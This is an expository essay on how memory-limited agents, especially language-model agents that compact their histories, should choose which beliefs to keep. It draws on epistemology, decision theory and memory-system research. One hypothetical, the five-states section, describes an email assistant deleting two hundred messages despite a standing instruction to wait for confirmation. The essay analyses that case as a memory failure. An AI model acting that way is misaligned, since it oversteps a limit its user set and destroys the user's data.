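# How an agent with limited memory should decide which propositions to keep beliefs about

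## Why beliefs cost memory and attention

An agent with finite memory cannot keep a belief about every proposition it might need. A retention policy is a rule for choosing which items to keep and which to drop when memory runs out. Philosophers have mostly asked which beliefs are worth having, and computer scientists what to delete when the store is full. People and machines face the same problem, but much of the recent work concerns AI agents built on language models, which can work for hours and have to shorten their own records as they go.

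*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks after three linked projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena. Quince's implementation is either complete or not, and Rue's audit receipt is either valid or not. Verbena can release the joint product only if the implementation is complete and the receipt is valid. Each of these two conditions has a 50% chance of being met, independently of the other. The assistant must later report the status of all three projects, and the penalty for a mistake is 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena.

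With no notes, the assistant's best guesses give an average loss of 3/8, and with both facts written down it makes no mistakes. If it has room for only one fact and writes down Quince's status, its average loss is 1/4. This is its decision loss, which measures how much worse it does than it could have done with its full history.

The assistant does better with a different one-word note, which records only whether Verbena is ready to release. If the note is "yes", the assistant can infer everything else. If it is "no", the assistant guesses that Quince and Rue are both incomplete and is wrong about each a third of the time. The average loss falls to 1/8, and no other yes-or-no note does better. But if the client then wants a fresh audit regardless of what happened to the old one, the only open question is whether Quince's work is reusable. An assistant with the previous note knows the answer,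 while one with the Verbena note has to guess if that note is "no".

### A probability for everything

On the standard Bayesian picture, an ideally rational agent has a probability for every proposition and every combination of propositions. It revises them all as evidence comes in, so it never has to choose which propositions to keep beliefs about.

No real agent has enough memory to store a full joint distribution over all the propositions it could consider. Each of n yes-or-no propositions can be true or false, so the distribution must assign a probability to each of 2^n combinations. The probabilities add up to one, so the last follows from the others, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to store. Two propositions need 3 numbers, ten need 1,023, and thirty need 1,073,741,823. At eight bytes a number, thirty propositions take up about 8.6 gigabytes and forty take up nearly nine terabytes. A person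 could write three hundred propositions about their own kitchen, and a full joint distribution over those would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Independence assumptions reduce how many numbers the agent must store. If it treats all n propositions as independent of one another, it needs only n numbers, so thirty propositions need thirty. But it can then no longer learn anything about one proposition from another. In the project example, the three probabilities would be 1/2 for Quince, 1/2 for Rue and 1/4 for Verbena. If the agent multiplies them as if they were independent, it gives a one-in-eight chance to Verbena being ready while Quince is incomplete, which the rules of the example make impossible.

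Most practical systems store some of the dependencies between propositions and ignore the rest. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram in which each proposition depends directly on only a few others. If no proposition has more than k direct influences, a network of n propositions needs at most n × 2^k numbers. Thirty propositions with up to three influences each therefore need at most 240 numbers, compared with about a billion to give every combination of the thirty its own probability. But someone has to decide which connections to leave out, and the agent will reason as if those connections did not exist. The network also covers only the propositions that someone put in it.

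Keeping beliefs takes time as well as storage, because the theory requires an agent's probabilities to respect every logical consequence of what it knows, and the agent has to work those consequences out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not show it.

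Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited memory, attention and computing time do and should choose. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behavior that real organisms have the information and computing power to carry out, and he introduced the term two years later. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defined it as rational choice that "takes into account the cognitive limitations of the decision-maker". One of his examples was chess, where the textbook method of examining every line of play would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means setting a threshold for what counts as good enough and taking the first option that meets it. Many economists instead treated a bounded agent as a maximizer with extra constraints, as the Stanford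 Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An agent with a hundred candidate notes and room for ten has about 17 trillion possible selections, so searching for the best one could easily take more computing than the notes justify. A satisficer avoids that search by keeping whatever meets its threshold, but the quality of what it keeps depends on where the threshold is set. The philosopher Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with trivialities starts from the same limits.

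### Five states that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "do not delete anything until I confirm". This is a standing constraint, an instruction that limits how the agent may do a task until the user withdraws it. A week later the assistant deletes two hundred messages. We can't tell from the deletion alone what had happened to the proposition that the assistant still needed confirmation, and there are at least five possibilities.

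The assistant may have disbelieved the proposition, perhaps because it took a later request to "please tidy this up" as the confirmation. Belief and disbelief are both positions on a proposition, and the agent has to store whichever one it holds.

The agent may have suspended judgment, meaning that it considered whether the constraint still applied, found the evidence unclear, and went ahead anyway. Suspension is also an attitude to the proposition, and it takes memory because the agent has to remember a question to keep it open. It is not quite the same as assigning a probability of one half. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half and has nothing left to investigate, while someone who has suspended judgment may still have good reason to check.

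The assistant may also have had the constraint in its files and never used it. In the project example, Lin and colleagues imagine a reader that applies the release rules when it has both facts, but falls back on "nothing is ready" when either is missing. If its memory contains only Quince's status, this reader's average cost is still 3/8, the same as with an empty memory, even though the stored fact could have brought the cost down to 1/4. Storing a fact without using it can also be right. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, give the case of a person who has changed jobs. The old employer's name is misleading in an answer about where the person works now, but it answers a question about the previous job.

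The assistant may instead have forgotten the constraint, meaning that it once had the text but can no longer reach it. Forgetting comes in degrees, because an agent can lose a fact but keep a way to recover it. A note that gives only the location of Rue's audit receipt carries no information about whether the receipt is valid, but it makes finding out much easier. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a pointer can carry no information about an answer and still reduce the work needed to recover it exactly.

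Finally, the assistant may never have considered the proposition, for example because the user gave the instruction to a different assistant. This is unawareness, which differs from uncertainty because the agent has no attitude to the proposition, not even doubt. Formal models of unawareness come later, along with the question of why a loss can go unnoticed.

These states call for different repairs. An agent that has suspended judgment can ask the user. An agent that stored the constraint but didn't use it needs a better way of looking things up, and one that forgot it needs access to the original conversation. An agent that never considered the constraint has no reason to do any of these things. Neither does an agent that has forgotten it completely and kept no pointer to it, because nothing in its notes shows that something is missing.

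### How a language-model agent remembers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and repeatedly feeds the results back to it until the job ends. The agent's memory has several parts that behave very differently.

The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has fixed. They store general knowledge, such as what an audit is. They do not normally change while the agent works, so they do not retain what a user tells it. Lin and colleagues mention two recent exceptions, Metis and MemT-1.0, which maintain a changing memory state inside the model's own computation.

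The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains the user's instructions, the agent's earlier output and whatever its tools have returned. A fact can affect what an ordinary model does next only if it is in the weights or the window.

Outside memory is files or databases that the agent can read and write. It can be very large and cheap. But stored text has no effect until it is copied into the window. This copying is called retrieval, and it happens when the text seems relevant to the current question.

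Li and Li's system, RD-Forget, keeps the whole history in an archive. When a question arrives, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the archive and marks the ones that newer facts have replaced. The software then ranks the entries, mainly by how many words they share with the question, and the model is called again to choose among them. Last, the software packs the chosen entries into a view of at most 2,048 tokens, skipping any that do not fit. This limit is the system's memory budget, the amount it can have in view at once. A fact can fail to reach the answer at any of these steps even though it is still in the archive.

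When an agent's context window is filling up, compaction software replaces the long working history with a shorter summary or selection, often written by the model itself, and the agent continues from there. Compaction has to select what to keep before the next question is known, whereas retrieval with RD-Forget selects what to show after the question arrives and can select again for the next one. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the software has saved the full record elsewhere.

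### Why longer tasks make this worse

If a job is short enough to fit in the context window, the agent never has to choose what to keep. But jobs are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure was doubling about every seven months. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving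 fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so a 16-hour task may produce far less than 16 hours of history. The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even so, a 16-hour horizon divided by 2.3 is about seven hours of skilled work, which is a lot to get through without forgetting anything.

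The measure is related to memory because of the kind of task METR counts as long. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only "if you know what you already tried". Such a task cannot be split into independent pieces, so the agent has to remember what it has already done.

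Losses also add up over a long job. Suppose that each compaction preserves a given instruction with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The instruction will probably survive one or two compactions, but after fourteen it is more likely gone than not, since 0.95^14 is about 0.49. Real compactions are probably not independent, because an instruction that survives the first summary may be more likely to survive the next, but the example illustrates how a method that works well in a one-hour test could fail in a job that lasts all day.

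Larger context windows help, and may be enough for many jobs. But even when there is room for another fact, including it gives the model more to sort through when working out which facts still apply. Li and Li tested a version of their system that left replaced facts active alongside the new ones. On 78 questions about information that had changed, accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 93.6% to 60.3%. This is evidence against the idea that keeping more is always safer, but the test does not isolate the effect of distraction, because some of the drop may come from old facts crowding out useful ones within the 2,048-token limit.

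A bounded agent therefore needs a retention policy, which raises the questions of which beliefs it should keep, given a memory budget and some idea of what lies ahead, and what it loses by following a reasonable rule. The assistant that wrote down only whether Verbena was ready had followed the best possible rule for the task it expected, but its notes left out the one fact it turned out to need, so it had to repeat some work. The loss would be much more serious if the missing item were a safety-relevant consideration, meaning a fact or rule whose absence would let the agent take a seriously harmful action, and if nothing in the agent's notes showed that it had ever been there.

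## Philosophical arguments about which beliefs are not worth having

Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with trivialities began as an objection to logical closure, the demand that people believe everything that follows from what they already believe. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that logic describes what follows from what, whereas reasoning is a way of changing one's mind. Someone who sees that their beliefs imply q may find q absurd and give up one of those beliefs instead. Or q may be true but not worth believing.

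A person with twenty unrelated beliefs can combine them with "and" into more than a million pointless conclusions, all of which follow from the original twenty. With "or" the number becomes infinite, because "Paris is in France or q" follows from "Paris is in France" whatever q is. Harman thought it irrational to spend time and memory on believing as many of these as possible.

Harman's limit applies only to explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. Anyone who can add believes implicitly that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, but this belief takes up no memory because they can work it out when they need it. This works well for sums, but not for a fact like the validity of Rue's audit receipt, which the assistant cannot derive from anything else it knows.

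Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, made clutter avoidance one of several rules for revising beliefs. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, lists two others that bear on memory. Under the Interest Condition, you should add a new belief only if you are interested in whether it is true. Under the Get Back Principle, you should not give up a belief that you could immediately and rationally reinstate. An agent with a full memory should do the reverse and delete such beliefs first, because it loses least by deleting what it can reinstate at once. This is no objection to Harman, who meant the principle for reasoned changes of mind, but it does show that a good rule for reasoning can be a bad rule for deciding which beliefs to keep.

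Feldman accepted that the clutter argument defeats full logical closure, but he still thought that people should believe the obvious consequences of what they actually believe. Harman had objected that a chain of obvious steps can reach any consequence, so this weaker rule would require as much as full closure. Feldman answered that someone who believes P ought to believe its obvious consequence Q, but the rule does not apply to what follows from Q until they believe Q. This seems right, but the weaker rule still produces clutter, since most of the million "and" statements above are obvious.

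Feldman also complained that Harman never identified the goal behind his "oughts". If your boss rewards people for having many trivial beliefs, then perhaps you ought to form them. The complaint applies to any retention policy, because you can't judge whether a belief is worth its space without first deciding what beliefs are for. In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) warned about Harman's general pattern of reasoning, in which one of two methods is too hard, so the other must be rational. Believing everything is too hard, but it doesn't follow that any particular way of believing less is good.

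### Friedman's argument about junk

In 2018 the philosopher Jane Friedman used the problem of mental clutter to argue for the more radical claim that evidence alone never requires, or even permits, anyone to believe anything. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) sets out her argument in detail and then disputes it.

Friedman starts with subject matters, which she treats as questions about whether something is so, such as whether it will rain in Miami. A subject matter is junk for a person, in a given world and at a given time, if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of the interests that the person has in that world and at that time. (A "world" here is a complete way that things could be, and it is in the definition because the same person could have had different interests.) A proposition is junk if the question of whether it is true is junk,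 so "it will rain" and "it will not rain" are always junk together. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a proposition is junk for you now, you must not believe it now.
2. A proposition can be junk for you even when you have excellent evidence for it.
3. So any rule that goes by evidence alone, whether it is "believe what your evidence strongly supports" or only "you may believe what your evidence strongly supports", will sometimes require or permit a belief that you must not have.
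4. A rule that does this is not a genuine rule about belief.

So every genuine rule about belief has to mention the believer's interests as well as the evidence. Someone who rejects step 4 can still accept a weaker conclusion, that rules based on evidence alone are genuine but people's interests regularly override them. Under either conclusion, what a person should believe depends partly on what they care about.

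### The defense of clutter

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues deny step 1. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and equally good evidence that if it rains your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in whether your neighbor will take an umbrella, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog, and the answer is obviously yes. Under Friedman's principle, you must not draw that conclusion. They find this very hard to accept, because they see no grounds for criticizing you for drawing it once the question has come up and you can see the answer.

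A defender of the principle could reply that asking a question gives you an interest in it, so the belief about the umbrella stopped being junk when you wondered about it. But then the principle would never rule out an answer to a question you consider, and it would no longer depend on your practical aims, which were what made Friedman's conclusion radical. Another reply is to read the principle as requiring your beliefs and interests to match, which you could achieve by changing either one. But you would then have to take up an interest in umbrellas just to accept what your evidence shows, which is little better.

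Friedman has a better example to support her view. In it, you are standing outside the Chrysler Building in New York with limited time to count its windows. You could form many well-supported beliefs about the people coming out of Grand Central Station, but you would lose count, so it seems you ought not to form them. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that you shouldn't let yourself get distracted, but they think the mistake comes before you form the belief. By the time you conclude that more people are leaving the station than entering it, you have already asked the question, looked over at the entrance and paid attention to the crowd. Believing the answer may then take almost no extra effort.

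They therefore propose that the rule should govern which questions you ask, not what you believe. You ought not to ask or consider a question that is junk for you, but once you have asked it, you may answer it as the evidence indicates. They test this with a case in which someone has hidden directions to a large sum of money in the text of a book of bird trivia, so you have to read the book carefully to find them. There is nothing wrong with keeping the facts about birds that you pick up on the way, but you shouldn't start wondering whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers. They write that if inquiring were your job, asking junk questions would hurt your performance review but might not get you fired, so the "ought" is a mild one.

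I think the umbrella case defeats step 1 as Friedman states it, since one effortless belief does no harm. I'm less sure it answers the worry behind the principle, which is about such beliefs piling up. Rasmussen (2026), in *An Informationally Novel Sense of Triviality for Harman's Clutter Principle*, raises a different problem, that a rule about inquiry is less effective against logical closure than Harman's original rule about belief. Rasmussen suggests instead that a consequence is trivial when it brings little new information. This handles the million "and" statements well, but it can't serve as a rule for which beliefs to keep, because every license plate you pass is new information too.

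### Forming, storing and attending

An agent forms a belief once, may store it for years and attends to it only now and then, and each of these takes its own resources. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues mostly discuss forming beliefs. In a footnote, they reject a rule about storing them, using the example of a stove you used to own that had a burner that ran hot. This mattered when you cooked on that stove. You have since moved and it no longer matters, but you still remember it, and surely there is nothing wrong with that.

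This is convincing for people, who probably have storage to spare. Dantas (2022), in *Epistemic Sanity or Why You Shouldn't be Opinionated or Skeptical*, notes that researchers accept no interesting limit on how much human long-term memory can hold, but that learning new things can make old ones harder to retrieve. If so, clutter mainly affects people by making things harder to find. But if an agent can view only 2,048 tokens at once, a note about an old stove may take the place of something it needs. Keeping the note in view may then be a mistake, even though there is still nothing wrong with believing it. Compaction often combines the choice of what to store and the choice of what to keep in view into a single step.

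Another problem with Friedman's principle is that it only sorts propositions into junk and not junk, whereas an agent with a full memory needs to rank them. If the agent has forty useful notes and room for ten, a ban on junk does not help it choose which ten to keep. If it has room left after storing every useful note, filling that room with junk does no harm unless the junk gets in the way, as the outdated facts did in Li and Li's test.

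### Is there a duty to believe?

Harman and Friedman ask when a person should do without a belief. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues that people also have an epistemic obligation to form a belief if they have sufficient evidence for it and nothing defeats that evidence. Following Jonathan Ichikawa, Simion calls the study of such obligations positive epistemology, in contrast to negative epistemology, which only restricts what people may believe. Simion's motivating examples are people who ignore good evidence about climate change or the safety of vaccines.

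In one argument, Simion uses a case of conflicting evidence to conclude that evidence for a belief creates obligations. A reliable friend tells you when a train arrives, and then an equally reliable friend gives you a different time. You have to become less confident in what the first friend told you, so evidence against a belief creates an obligation. But the first friend's word still carries some weight, because you aren't obliged to conclude that it was wrong. Simion holds that a mere permission to believe could not carry any weight against an obligation, so the first friend's word must create an obligation too.

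The weak point is the claim about permissions. An old friend's unexpected visit can make it fine to miss a meeting you would otherwise have to attend, but it would not be wrong to attend anyway. If evidence can likewise justify a belief without requiring it, the conclusion does not follow.

Simion also argues that the function of our cognitive systems is to produce knowledge, just as the function of lungs is to take in oxygen. Lungs that fail to absorb oxygen when there is plenty of it around are malfunctioning, and so is a mind that fails to take up evidence within easy reach. The limit to evidence within easy reach is important, because Simion does not think that you have to form beliefs about everything at the edge of your visual field, which nobody could fully process.

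In a footnote, Simion allows that practical obligations can override the epistemic one, so it may be all right overall to ignore information we are not interested in. This is close to the weaker version of Friedman's conclusion. But for Simion, ignoring the information still violates a real obligation, even if you have a good excuse, while on Friedman's strict view there was never anything in favor of believing it. Someone designing a memory system on Simion's principle would want a reason for each thing it leaves out. Simion's duty is to form beliefs, however, and it includes no rule about how long to keep them.

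### Suspending judgment and forgetting

An agent that wants fewer beliefs can also suspend judgment or forget. Dantas treats both, along with clutter avoidance, as ways for a limited mind to stay able to learn more. He favors scoring a set of beliefs as (t − f)/(t + f + c), where t is the amount of truth in it, f the amount of falsehood, and c a positive constant. If c is 10 and there are no falsehoods, ten fully held true beliefs score 0.5, twenty score 0.67, and thirty score 0.75. Each extra truth adds less than the one before, which Dantas uses to represent how new memories interfere with old ones.

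Dantas calls a belief relevant if holding it increases how much the agent can expect to improve its score by further reasoning and investigation. Dantas prefers this to a test based on the agent's interests because a conspiracy theorist is very interested in the conspiracy, yet beliefs about it should not be filling up his mind. Dantas also argues that suspending judgment takes few resources when there is no evidence either way, but at least as many as believing when the agent has the evidence in front of it.

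Dantas draws on an argument by the philosopher Kourken Michaelian that a good memory would drop records it has not retrieved lately. The world changes, so older records are more likely to be out of date, and forgetting them is a way to get rid of false ones. This is a sensible rule for phone numbers and opening hours. But recent use is only a rough guide to whether a record is still true, since a fact that rarely matters and hardly ever changes can go unused for years and remain true.

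In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu (2022) argues that we sometimes owe it to other people to forget things about them, because everyone has a fundamental interest in shaping who they are and how they appear to others. Courts used to destroy juvenile arrest records for this reason. A more recent example is Mario Costeja González, who had paid off his debts but found that a Google search for his name still led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his home. In 2014 a European court ruled that the notices could stay online but that Google had to remove its links to them.

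Basu distinguishes no-trace forgetting, archival forgetting and siloing. No-trace forgetting erases the information completely. In archival forgetting, the information fades but you could still recall it with effort. In siloing, you keep the information but separate it from the rest of your thinking. RD-Forget is archival because it keeps everything but shows the model only a selection. Basu points out that if no-trace forgetting succeeded, nobody would know about it.

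The duty to forget is prima facie, meaning that weightier considerations can defeat it. Basu's example is whistleblowing, where the public's right to know about misconduct can outweigh the privacy of the person responsible. There are also duties to remember. Basu thinks that what we treat as unimportant reflects our values, so other people can fairly complain when we forget something we should have remembered. Basu answers the objection that nobody chooses what to forget by arguing that we have some indirect control, since memories we don't maintain often fade, and cites experiments in which people managed to forget lists of words when told to.

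### A guest who is not expected back

Suppose a friend brings a visiting cousin to your house for dinner. On her way out, the cousin mentions that she has a severe sesame allergy. She lives on another continent, and nobody expects her to come back. Two years later she comes back, and you make noodles with sesame paste.

This is the hardest kind of case for Friedman's principle, because the principle makes whether a belief is junk depend on your interests at a particular time. You could say that you have always had an interest in not poisoning your guests, but whether believing the cousin serves that interest depends on what "serves" means. If it means what will actually help, the allergy was never junk, but you couldn't have known that at the door. If it means what you could reasonably expect to help, the allergy was junk and you were required not to believe her. If a bare possibility of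 future use is enough, almost nothing is junk and the principle is empty, for much the same reason as when asking a question counted as having an interest in it.

Harman's Interest Condition has the same difficulty, since you may have had no interest in her diet once the meal was over. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues would let you believe her. But if the question is junk, you ought not to ask how severe the allergy is or whether it includes sesame oil, and you will need to know both in two years. Their stove example suggests that you may keep the belief, but they give no reason why you should.

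On Simion's view you ought to believe the cousin, because people are reliable sources on their own allergies, but you could forget about the allergy the next morning without breaking the rule. The belief also does badly by Dantas's test, because it hardly helps you discover other truths. Its value lies in preventing a harm. Under Michaelian's rule you would forget it too, since two years is a long time for a record to go unused.

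Basu's account comes closest to explaining what went wrong. Your cousin told you about her allergy willingly, so you had no duty to forget it, and she has grounds for complaint if you treated it as unimportant. Even if you had learned of it by reading a prescription in her bag, the danger to her would presumably override any duty to forget. Basu considers the interests of the person the belief is about, whereas Friedman's definition includes only the believer's. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues remark in a footnote that Friedman's definition therefore leaves no proper place for moral reasons to believe something.

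A policy that judges each belief separately can be right about nearly every one and still be more likely than not to drop something you will need. Suppose that over the years forty guests with allergies come to dinner, and that each has a 2% chance of returning, independently of the others. For each guest, you can reasonably expect that they won't be back. But the chance that at least one of them returns is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, so if you forget all their allergies and later need one, that isn't just bad luck.

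Mistakes are also easier to correct when you are forming a belief than when you are dropping one. While the cousin is at the door, you can ask her to repeat herself, but once she has gone, your memory may be the only record of her allergy. You could write the allergy next to her name in your address book. You could also ask every guest about allergies before you cook, which replaces forty beliefs with one habit. This works as long as you remember to ask and there is someone to ask.

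### What is left to measure

These arguments are good at ruling out rules that can't be right. They show that a limited agent doesn't have to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and that a policy based only on the agent's present interests will sometimes discard beliefs the agent will need later. They are less reliable when they depend on intuitions about particular cases. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on such intuitions, and say it is hard to see how to make progress without them.

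The arguments also depend on facts that thought experiments can't settle. One is whether extra beliefs are a burden at all, which the philosopher Igor Douven has doubted. If they aren't, people have little reason to avoid clutter, though a language model with a full context window still has reason to. Two others are how often a discarded fact turns out to be needed and how much harm its absence does. For example, whether to remember a visiting cousin's sesame allergy depends on how likely she is to come back, how ill she would get, and how much of a burden it is to remember.

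## What a stored belief is worth to a future decision

Decision theory approaches the question about the cousin's allergy by calculating the value of information, which is how much having the information is expected to improve a decision. Suppose you get one point for correctly guessing whether a sauce contains sesame, and both answers are equally likely. A blind guess earns half a point on average. Following a taster who is right three times in four would raise your average to 3/4, so the taster's opinion is worth 1/4 of a point. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general formula, which is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the information minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. In the 1960s the engineer Ronald Howard treated this difference as the most a decision maker should pay for the information.

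In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof step by step. Let g(k, j) be the expected payoff of act j when an observation has result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result and then add up the payoffs. Someone who doesn't look has to pick a single act and add up its payoffs over all the results:

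Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Looking before choosing can't lower the expected value of the choice, because a person who has looked can still choose the same act they would have chosen without looking. The expected value stays the same only when one act is best whatever the result. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related one in 1931.

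Good answered the objection that his theorem covers only new observations, and not evidence you already have, by arguing that existing evidence is a kind of record and that consulting the record is itself an observation. On this view, an agent deciding what to store is deciding which observations it can make later.

Skyrms states the theorem's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must cost nothing and must not change the facts, as striking a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be sure that it will draw the right conclusion from what it sees and then choose the best act. The theorem's conclusion is false without these assumptions, as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out. Stored beliefs take up room, and the reader of a note may misunderstand it, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent should keep everything.

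### Comparing sources for every decision at once

The taster's opinion is worth 1/4 only in that guessing game. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than a second if, for any decision, someone using the first could match every level of risk attainable with the second. He proved that the first is more informative whenever you can reproduce the second's results from the first's by adding noise or throwing something away, which economists now call garbling. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited two other statisticians with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction. *The Theorems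 of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the finished theorem: one source is a garbling of another exactly when no Bayesian decision maker, with any prior beliefs and any losses, would do better with the first source than with the second.

Forgetting is a simple case of garbling, since hearing two tasters and forgetting what the second said leaves you with the same information as hearing only the first. A summary is a garbling of the history it came from. For a perfect reader with free access to both, a summary can't be more useful than the full history at any task, and a summary of that summary can't be more useful than the first summary.

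The theorem is less useful for choosing between two different summaries. In the project example, an assistant can't always work out Quince's status from whether Verbena is ready, or whether Verbena is ready from Quince's status. Neither note is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some decision. The Verbena note was better for the original report, and the Quince note once the client wanted a fresh audit. Any ranking of such notes depends on an assumption, stated or not, about future tasks.

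### Value in the history, in storage and in use

To put a number on a particular memory M, Lin and colleagues compare it with an empty one. Let R(M) be the lowest expected loss that any permitted reader can achieve with M. The value of the memory is then

V(M) = R(empty) − R(M).

In the project example, the loss of 3/8 with an empty memory has three equal parts of 1/8. The assistant is wrong about Quince half the time and about Rue half the time, each with a penalty of 1/4. Its best guess about Verbena, "not ready", is wrong a quarter of the time, with a penalty of 1/2. Storing Quince's status removes only the loss from Quince, because the assistant still has to guess about Verbena whenever Quince is complete.

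The table adds the reader from earlier that gives up and answers "nothing is ready" unless it has both facts.

| What is in memory | Lowest possible loss | This reader's loss | Value retained | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Quince's status | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Both facts | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The history was worth 3/8 for this task. An assistant that stores only Quince's status loses 1/4 when it writes the note, and this reader does not use the remaining 1/8.

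Developers can't easily tell from results alone whether the memory or the reader is causing the errors. Lin and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question with even odds and a reader that always answers "no". Putting the answer in memory leaves the error rate at 1/2, and so does using a better reader while the memory is empty. The error rate falls to zero only after both changes, so developers will credit whichever one they made second.

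Comparing a system's results with and without its memory can also overstate how much useful information the memory contains. Suppose the right answer is always "no", so a competent reader needs no memory. A badly designed reader answers "yes" when its memory is empty, and is always wrong. Given a note with the right answer, it answers "no" and is always right. The memory appears very valuable, although it only made up for a fault in the reader.

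### A simple score for each record

A retention policy would be easy to run if each record had its own score. In *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, Chen and Cheng (2026) derive such a score, the total loss that the record is expected to prevent in later decisions that need it. The formula is E[c × D], where D is 1 if at least one later decision needs the record and 0 otherwise, and c is the total loss that the record would prevent in those decisions.

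Suppose the visiting cousin has a 2% chance of coming back and an allergic reaction counts as a loss of 1,000. The note about the cousin's sesame allergy then scores 20. A regular guest who hates olives will come ten times, and a spoiled dinner counts as a loss of 1, so the note about olives scores 10. The sesame note is worth more, even though you will probably never use it. A policy that ranked notes by how often they are used would put the olive note first. You can add the scores even if the needs are related, as when the cousin always travels with a brother who has his own allergy. If every record takes up the same space, the best policy is to keep the ones with the highest scores.

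The derivation assumes that each decision needs exactly one record, that the reader applies the record correctly if it is present, and that the loss is fixed if it is missing. It also assumes that the store does not change until the agent has made all the decisions. This last assumption fails for any agent that compacts its history repeatedly. If the sesame note has a 0.95 chance of surviving each compaction, and the cousin comes back after fourteen compactions, its score falls from 20 to about 9.8. Awkwardly, this correction makes a record look less worth keeping today because it is likely to disappear later.

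### Where scoring one by one fails

Some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose a staircase lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position. If each switch is independently as likely to be up as down, knowing the position of one still leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, but knowing both tells you which it is. A policy that scores each fact separately gives both a score of zero and drops them.

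Duplicates cause a different error. Suppose an agent has two notes recording the same standing constraint, "do not delete anything until I confirm". A policy that scores each note as if memory were otherwise empty will value both and waste space on the second copy. Scoring each note by what the agent would lose if only that note disappeared is more dangerous. Both notes then score zero because each duplicates the other, and a policy that drops all zero-scoring notes in one pass loses the constraint.

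Whether two facts are duplicates can also depend on the decision. In the guessing game about the sauce, one taster's opinion is worth 1/4, and adding a second, equally good taster leaves the value at 1/4. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* includes this result as an exercise. If the tasters agree, you give the same answer you would have given after hearing only the first, and if they disagree, the odds are even again, so you do no better than by following the first.

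Now suppose you are deciding whether to serve the sauce to the cousin. Serving a safe sauce gains 1, serving one with sesame loses 5, and leaving it out gains 0. Serving it is better on average only if you are more than 5/6 sure that it is safe. If one taster tells you it is safe, you are only 3/4 sure and would still leave it out, so one opinion alone is worth nothing. If both tasters tell you it is safe, you are 9/10 sure and you serve it, for an average gain of 0.4. Both say so five times in sixteen, so the two opinions together are worth 5/16 × 0.4 = 1/8.

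The project example has a milder case of this. Each fact alone is worth 1/8, but the pair is worth 3/8, because the assistant needs both to be sure about Verbena in every case. When records can replace each other or the reader needs them together, Chen and Cheng compare the expected losses of whole stores. They also allow treating related facts, such as a measurement and its calibration, as one unit. Comparing whole stores is right in principle, but the number of possible stores grows so fast that finding the best one can be very hard.

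### Seeing a cue before choosing

An agent chooses better if it learns something about the next task before deciding what to store. In Chen and Cheng's example, someone tells an assistant, "We can move it to Friday". The assistant has room to save either the date or a link for passing the request on. The date is more useful if the speaker can approve the change and the calendar accepts edits. If the speaker can only give advice, the assistant will need the link to find someone who can approve the change.

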